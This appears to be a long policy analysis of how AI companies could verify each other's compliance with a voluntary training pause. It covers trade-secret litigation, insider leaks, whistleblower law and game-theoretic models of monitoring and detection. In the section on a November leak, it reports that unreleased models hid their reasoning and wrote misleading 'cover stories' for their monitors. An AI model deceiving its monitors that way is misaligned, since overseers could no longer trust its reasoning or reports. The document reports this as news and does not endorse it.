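xAI started with one engineer. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, who had worked on its chatbot Grok, and accused him of copying confidential files before he resigned to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from generative-AI work at OpenAI.

The following month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken Grok's source code and other confidential information to their new jobs. xAI accused two of them of stealing code when they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. But xAI did not allege that the recruiter had told them to steal it.

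Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because of that gap. To succeed under the federal statute, a company has to specify its secrets, how it protected them, and how the defendant obtained and used them, according to a note on the suit by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote (quoted in NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI also had not alleged that its former staff used stolen secrets once they were at OpenAI.

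Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend the complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

The amended case focused on Li, particularly a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation. She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again, though it could appeal. She wrote that a further attempt would be "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Li himself had done wrong.

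Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised Lin's view that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. B may therefore try to learn about A by asking the engineer what she did there. B still can't lawfully use a secret in her answer, but A would struggle to prove that B had done so, because a conversation doesn't leave traces on laptops and servers as copied files do. xAI sued OpenAI but couldn't describe any use of its secrets that satisfied the judge.

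A 2026 Ninth Circuit decision in a case between two electrical equipment makers may make trade secret suits even harder to win. The court, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, threw out a $40 million verdict because the jury had been wrongly told that the defendant had to prove the secrets could have been discovered lawfully (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). OpenAI still has reason to be careful with recruits, because Apple has accused it of working with former Apple employees to take confidential information and speed up its hardware business (Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*).

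### A resignation and a leak

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, was well placed to compare two frontier developers because he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he publicly resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

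*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

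The exchange contained news about safeguards, which a rival would want before ending a pause. Hubinger was in charge of the work and his admission went against his employer's interest, so it deserves more weight than a safety grade. But neither man disclosed anything about a training run, a date or an amount of computing power. Coxon must have known far more about pre-training at both companies, but he said only that progress was not slowing, so a rival learned almost nothing from him about where Anthropic stood.

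In the leak that followed in November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) also reported that models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

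Neither company denied that it had such models. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the company's delay of pre-training.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, and some of it matches what the companies have published. OpenAI had put an internal model on its loss chart two days earlier, and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. But "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, and the article doesn't date the next training run. Mills mostly describes the two companies together, so an analyst at Google couldn't tell which was ahead. The sources were also worried enough to call a reporter, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

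The debate about internal-only models matters most to anyone planning a pause, because outsiders will depend more on insiders to learn about the frontier if the companies stop releasing their best models.

### What protects people who speak out

Companies have sometimes tried to stop former staff from criticising them. In 2024 OpenAI had to abandon exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, had refused to sign one. In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause in their contracts that bans criticism for life. They had checked their contracts after two colleagues resigned in October over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said it doesn't apply the restriction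 to former employees and had removed it for new hires (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)), but the clause remains in the older contracts.

Whistleblower law overrides such clauses in some circumstances. Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract can't prevent an employee from making a "protected disclosure", such as one about a danger to health or safety. Protection is fairly straightforward for employees who go to a regulator, but those who go to the press must meet stricter conditions, such as having raised the matter with their employer first or having good reason to fear retaliation.

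California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company who can act on it. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. None of these American laws protects an engineer who contacts a rival company instead.

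Breaching a voluntary pause would not normally break the law, so an employee who reported a breach might have no protection. SB 53 may offer a way around this because it requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If the members of a pause wrote their promises into those frameworks, secretly restarting a training run would break state law. An employee could then report it to the attorney general, and any resulting lawsuit would be public. A member could still change its framework, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. That delay is long compared with a 60-day waiting period, but the arrangement would still be better than anything staff can rely on now.

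### Do rivals already know?

Some people in the industry assume that the leading developers know each other's positions well, because their researchers have worked together, live in the same city and move between the companies. The speed at which methods spread supports this view. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for years and that the technique then reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "just in a few months" (Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*).

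However, McGrew's list includes DeepSeek, and Chinese developers mostly don't compete for the same researchers, as Fortune (2026) observed when several people left the start-up Thinking Machines. DeepSeek probably didn't rely on former OpenAI staff. OpenAI had released a reasoning model in September 2024, so everyone could see that the approach worked and try to reproduce it. Quick imitation of a released model is weak evidence that rivals know about unreleased ones.

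The companies' own statements suggest that they don't know enough about each other, which fits Cotra's remark that developers learn about their competitors mainly from public material. Pachocki thought competitors could learn something from OpenAI's loss record, and Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from competitors. Neither would make much sense if recruits had already passed that information on. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark regards automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and may want laws that force companies to disclose more about it.

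Even a well-informed recruit's knowledge is also limited. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure of their speed-up, so an engineer who left that autumn could have passed on an impression of it but not a reliable figure.

Hires are better evidence of whether something exists, such as a secret training run. DeepMind keeps 78% of its staff over two years, which means about 3% leave every three months. If one in four of those leavers goes to Anthropic, any one employee has about a 0.8% chance of joining Anthropic during a three-month run. If 100 people know about the run, the chance that at least one of them moves to Anthropic before it ends is 54%. If only 20 know, the chance is 14%.

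These odds assume that nobody has to wait before starting a new job and that people leave independently of each other. DeepMind's departures have also risen relative to its hires since SignalFire collected its data. Staff who object to a breach might be especially likely to leave, which would raise the odds. But the recruit would have to break a confidentiality agreement to tell anyone, and a company that meant to cheat would tell few of its staff.

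So the first view is roughly right about methods and about which companies are broadly ahead. But the sceptics have the better case on the decisions in a pause, because those decisions depend on particular training runs and dates.

### The five tests

| | A new hire | Staff who speak in public |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Unreleased models and internal research, as far as the person's own work went | Unreleased models, in general terms |
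| Subject | Can include training runs, computing power and research speed-up | Mostly dangers and safeguards |
| Freshness | Days old in California, often six months or more after a British waiting period | Whenever someone decides to speak |
| Reliability | Memory without documents, though several recruits from one team can be compared | Better with many sources, but readers can't question them |
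| Use | Reaches the rival directly, but the law forbids acting on secret plans | Anyone may act on it |

A new hire can do well on the first three tests, which no other channel to a rival can do. But B would find it hard to act on what she reports. If B accused A of restarting a training run, A would ask how B knew. An honest answer would expose the engineer to a lawsuit and B to a trade-secret claim, and A could still say that she had misunderstood or that the plan had changed after she left. B would find it safer to restart its own training without saying anything, even though A might have kept its promise.

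## How visible a rival's pause would have to be: a worked example

A company that has heard nothing alarming from recruits, evaluators or published data still has to decide whether this means its rival has paused. How much evidence it needs depends on what it would gain from a joint pause and what it would lose by pausing alone. The example below uses illustrative numbers for both, since nobody has measured them for real companies.

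### Two companies, two choices

Companies A and B each decide once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives A's payoffs, and B faces the same ones.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 | −4 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

A does best if both pause, because it gets time for safety work and keeps its place. It does slightly worse if it races while B pauses, because it gains a lead but also builds a more dangerous model sooner. If both race, they face that danger without gaining a lead. If A pauses alone, it loses its place and B's model is no less dangerous.

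Let q be the chance, in A's judgement, that B pauses. A can then expect:

- from pausing: 4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4
- from racing: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Pausing is at least as good as racing when 8q − 4 ≥ 2q + 1, so q has to be at least 5/6, or about 83%. At even odds, A expects 2 from racing and 0 from pausing, so it would race even though both companies would rather pause together.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters who trust each other can bring down a stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a rabbit alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI race is a stag hunt if the players fear disaster enough. In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat on a partner who is certain to cooperate, so the post argues that the hard part is verification and assurance, and that little enforcement is needed.

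### What silence is worth

Suppose A starts at even odds and has a channel that never raises an alarm about a rival that has paused. If B is racing, the channel misses it with probability m. A hears nothing. Silence was certain if B paused and had probability m if B didn't, so by Bayes' rule A's belief that B has paused becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

To get this up to 5/6, m must be 0.2 or less, which means the channel has to detect at least four out of five rivals that race.

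How good the channel must be depends heavily on how likely A already thinks it is that B will pause. If A starts at 80%, a channel that misses 80% of racing rivals is good enough. If A starts at 25%, the channel can miss only about 7%. Two companies with a history of lawsuits or broken access agreements would need much better monitoring than two that trusted each other.

A channel that covers only released models has an m close to 1 during a 90-day pause, the longer of the two waits that Amodei suggested. The largest training runs probably last at least that long, so one that B started secretly on the first day would still be going when the pause ended. Suppose B has a 5% chance of revealing the run, perhaps by releasing something suspiciously strong. Then m is 0.95, and 90 days of silence raise A's belief that B has paused from 50% to 51%.

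Anthropic would learn more from recruits. If 100 people at DeepMind know about a secret run, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them moves to Anthropic in time. The chance of missing the run, m, is therefore at least 0.46, so hearing nothing would raise Anthropic's confidence that DeepMind has paused to 68% at most.

### Why weak channels don't add up

A could combine several channels. If three of them each miss 60% of racing rivals, and they fail independently, all three miss with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If none of the three detects racing, A's confidence that its rival has paused rises to about 82%, just short of what it needs. A fourth such channel, also detecting nothing, would raise it to 89%.

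But real channels don't fail independently, because B's decision to hide a run affects all of them. B would tell few employees, so a recruit from B would be less likely to reveal the run. It would train on rented chips that nobody associates with B and leave the run out of the records that evaluators see.

The effect can be large. Suppose that half of the time, a racing B hides its run so thoroughly that no channel can detect it. The other half of the time B is careless, and each channel independently has only a 20% chance of missing the run. Each channel still misses 60% of the time overall (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), but all three now miss together 50.4% of the time. If none of them detects a run, A's confidence that B has paused rises to 66% instead of 82%. A hundred more channels of this kind would raise it to no more than 67%. A would gain more from one channel that B couldn't anticipate,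 or that worked even against a careful cheat, such as a complete account of B's chips.

### False alarms

So far the example has assumed that the channel never raises a false alarm about a company that is keeping to the pause. Suppose instead that A checks on B every week and that each check has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of a 13-week pause passing without one is 0.9^13, or about 25%. If B also checks on A in the same way, the chance that neither company gets a false alarm falls to about 6%.

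One false alarm could end the pause. Say A is 90% sure that B has paused, and its weekly check catches a racing rival 80% of the time but wrongly flags a paused one 10% of the time. After an alarm, A's belief that B has paused drops to 53% (0.09 out of 0.17), far below the 83% it needs to stay paused, so A would restart. B, which had kept its promise, would see A racing and restart too.

To have a 90% chance of getting through 13 weeks without a false alarm, A would need checks that give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Alternatively, it could wait for a second check to confirm each alarm. If the errors are independent, both checks give a false alarm only 1% of the time, and the chance of 13 weeks without a confirmed false alarm rises to 88%. But A would respond more slowly, since each pair of checks catches a racing rival only 64% of the time. Some errors would also repeat. A data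 centre that looks busy because it is serving customers will look just as busy the second time, so the confirming check should use a different method, such as asking an evaluator inside the building.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but racing while the rival pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, because the lead benefits A more than the extra danger harms it. Racing then gives A 4q + 1, and pausing still gives 8q − 4. Pausing is better only if q is above 5/4, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A could watch every chip B owned and knew for certain that B had stopped, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by pausing.

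This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who favour racing usually see the contest this way, though the paper rejects that view. The LessWrong post gives a rule for telling the two games apart. If W is the value of winning and D is the badness of disaster, racing alone beats a joint pause only if the chance of disaster is below W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

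By that reasoning, 3 is the better number. But the post compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. A company that cheats on a 90-day pause adds much less to the chance of disaster than one that builds superintelligence when nobody else would have, and it might still gain a valuable lead. So 5 may be more accurate for short pauses.

#### Catching a breach in time

If the payoff from a successful breach is 5, seeing a rival's breach helps only if a member can respond to it. Let d be the chance that B discovers A's breach early enough to restart before A's lead matters. A gets 1 if B restarts in time, the same as if both had raced from the start, and 5 otherwise. Cheating is therefore worth 5 − 4d on average, which is no better than the 4 from pausing if d is at least 1/4.

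Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the same condition for two countries that pause AI development and pay for monitoring. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breach, though Gan notes that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The result also depends on the injured country's willingness to restart development, which Gan checks separately. In the two-company example, B would restart because racing gives it 1 and staying paused gives it −4.

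If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be pausing or cheating, and a channel that catches a quarter of breaches detects nothing, A's confidence that B is pausing rises only to 57%. The same channel is just sufficient as a deterrent, however, so A can rely on B's pause because it knows that cheating wouldn't benefit B. This requires A to be right about B's payoffs and B to know that it might get caught. If B overestimates its ability to hide a breach, the deterrent fails without A noticing. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, so adequate monitoring makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one.

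The time available for a response also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's illustration, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that had stopped. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six months. The monitoring needed to deter it gets more expensive as that time shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pause is worth. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin at all if monitoring cost twice as much.

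In Gan's calibration, the weaker country catches up slowly because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 and would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably closer to that case, so they would have less time to react to each other than Gan's two countries do.

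#### How long a model may stay hidden

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two equally advanced firms that can either race or keep to the pace at which safety research advances. Each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag, and the length of that lag is the variable of interest. A firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work by the time the rival can react.

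What follows depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At low risk, the firms can't sustain a safe pace however short the lag.
- At intermediate risk, they can sustain it up to some maximum lag, because each expects the other to race once it discovers a breach.
- At high risk, they can sustain it at any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and they mention embedded evaluators such as METR as one way to do it. Their analysis probably makes long lags look more tolerable than they are, because they assume that a hidden AI system earns nothing and has no other use until its release. A real company could use the system to build the next one, so its hidden lead would grow faster.

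### Seeing progress and seeing restraint

In the example, A wants to know whether B has stopped. Much of the formal work on information in technology races is instead about knowing how capable a rival is, and some of it finds that this knowledge is dangerous.

The best-known result comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at full enmity it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

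For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity, maximum capability 2 | Half enmity, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. They then have little reason to gamble, whereas a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay in front. With full enmity, letting teams see each other's figures is more dangerous than letting each see only its own. The reverse is true in the second column, because a leader that minds losing less needs a smaller lead before it will act safely.

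Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a small lead only improves the odds, and "decisiveness" measures by how much. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close together cut corners. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in the model only when races are highly decisive. In their main illustration, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6, where a state that is ahead by 0.1 on a capability scale that runs to 1.44 wins about 65% of the time.

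Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. Openness would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik intensified competition, because it showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they gave priority to their own delayed satellite programme.

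A state or company that is far behind may not give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind pushed human players towards unsafe choices. A leader may respond better to news of a wide gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy human-level general AI for a long time, the leader no longer has to rush to get there first and can prioritise safety.

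None of this shows that companies would be safer if they couldn't see each other pause. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the players choose only once how careful to be, and they can't make an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when states can make agreements, because each state can then make its conduct depend on the others'. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

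In the models, members of a pause do have a reason to be selective about what they reveal. They can report that no training run above a given size is under way, which informs a rival of their restraint without revealing who is ahead. Publishing a loss record like OpenAI's would instead reveal their progress, and rivals still couldn't tell whether they were holding back. If the pause collapsed, a rival that had received only the first kind of information would know no more about the race than before.

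The companies can't avoid the subject of capability altogether, because each wants to know before it pauses whether it is behind. If the models are right, learning that they are equally capable would make two racing companies more reckless. It might also make a joint pause easier to accept, since neither would be giving up a lead or agreeing to stay behind.

### Is rough visibility enough?

The 83% threshold depends on the payoffs, so someone who thinks companies badly want a joint pause can fairly object that it is too high. Suppose racing alone is still worth 3 but a joint pause is worth 6 instead of 4. A then needs to be only 62.5% sure that B is pausing, and a single channel that misses 60% of racing rivals is just good enough. If the joint pause is worth 8, even odds are enough, so A needs no channel.

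Reducing the loss from pausing alone has a similar effect. If A loses only 1 by pausing while B races, perhaps because the first pause lasts two weeks, A needs to be 67% sure that B is pausing and can accept a channel that misses half the cases in which B races. Companies could therefore start with short pauses and lengthen them as they came to trust each other.

Formal models support the reply when the danger is great. In the high-risk case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps to the safe pace whatever it sees the other do, because racing would endanger its own profits too much. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that would stop if their rival did but fear that the rival may never stop. In their illustrative example, if news of a stop takes two units of time on average to arrive, a joint stop can hold even when each firm sees only a 9% chance that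 the other is willing to stop. Above about 17%, it can even be in a firm's interest to stop first. These thresholds are low because disaster in the example arrives quickly if the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger ends once both have stopped.

In that model, better visibility can prevent a joint stop. The faster a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the less it risks by continuing to race until it sees that stop. If both firms wait in this way, neither stops. When each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, a joint stop can hold if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. It breaks down when news is faster than that, and stopping becomes worthwhile again only when news takes less than about 0.6 units. Real companies should be less tempted to wait, because one that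 stopped on the agreed date could restart as soon as it saw that its rival had not stopped.

It is hard to tell from leaders' statements how strongly their companies prefer a joint pause. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers fit a stag hunt, but neither committed a company to anything. A company whose true payoff from racing alone was 5 would also have reason to say the same, in the hope that its rivals would stop.

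Both companies also have to share the preference. Suppose A values a joint pause at 8 and B values it at 4. A would pause if it were 50% sure that B would too, but B still needs to be 83% sure of A, so B needs a channel that catches four out of five breaches. If B can't get one, it will race, and A, knowing this, will race too. The company that values the pause more would therefore have to show its rival more than it needs to see in return.
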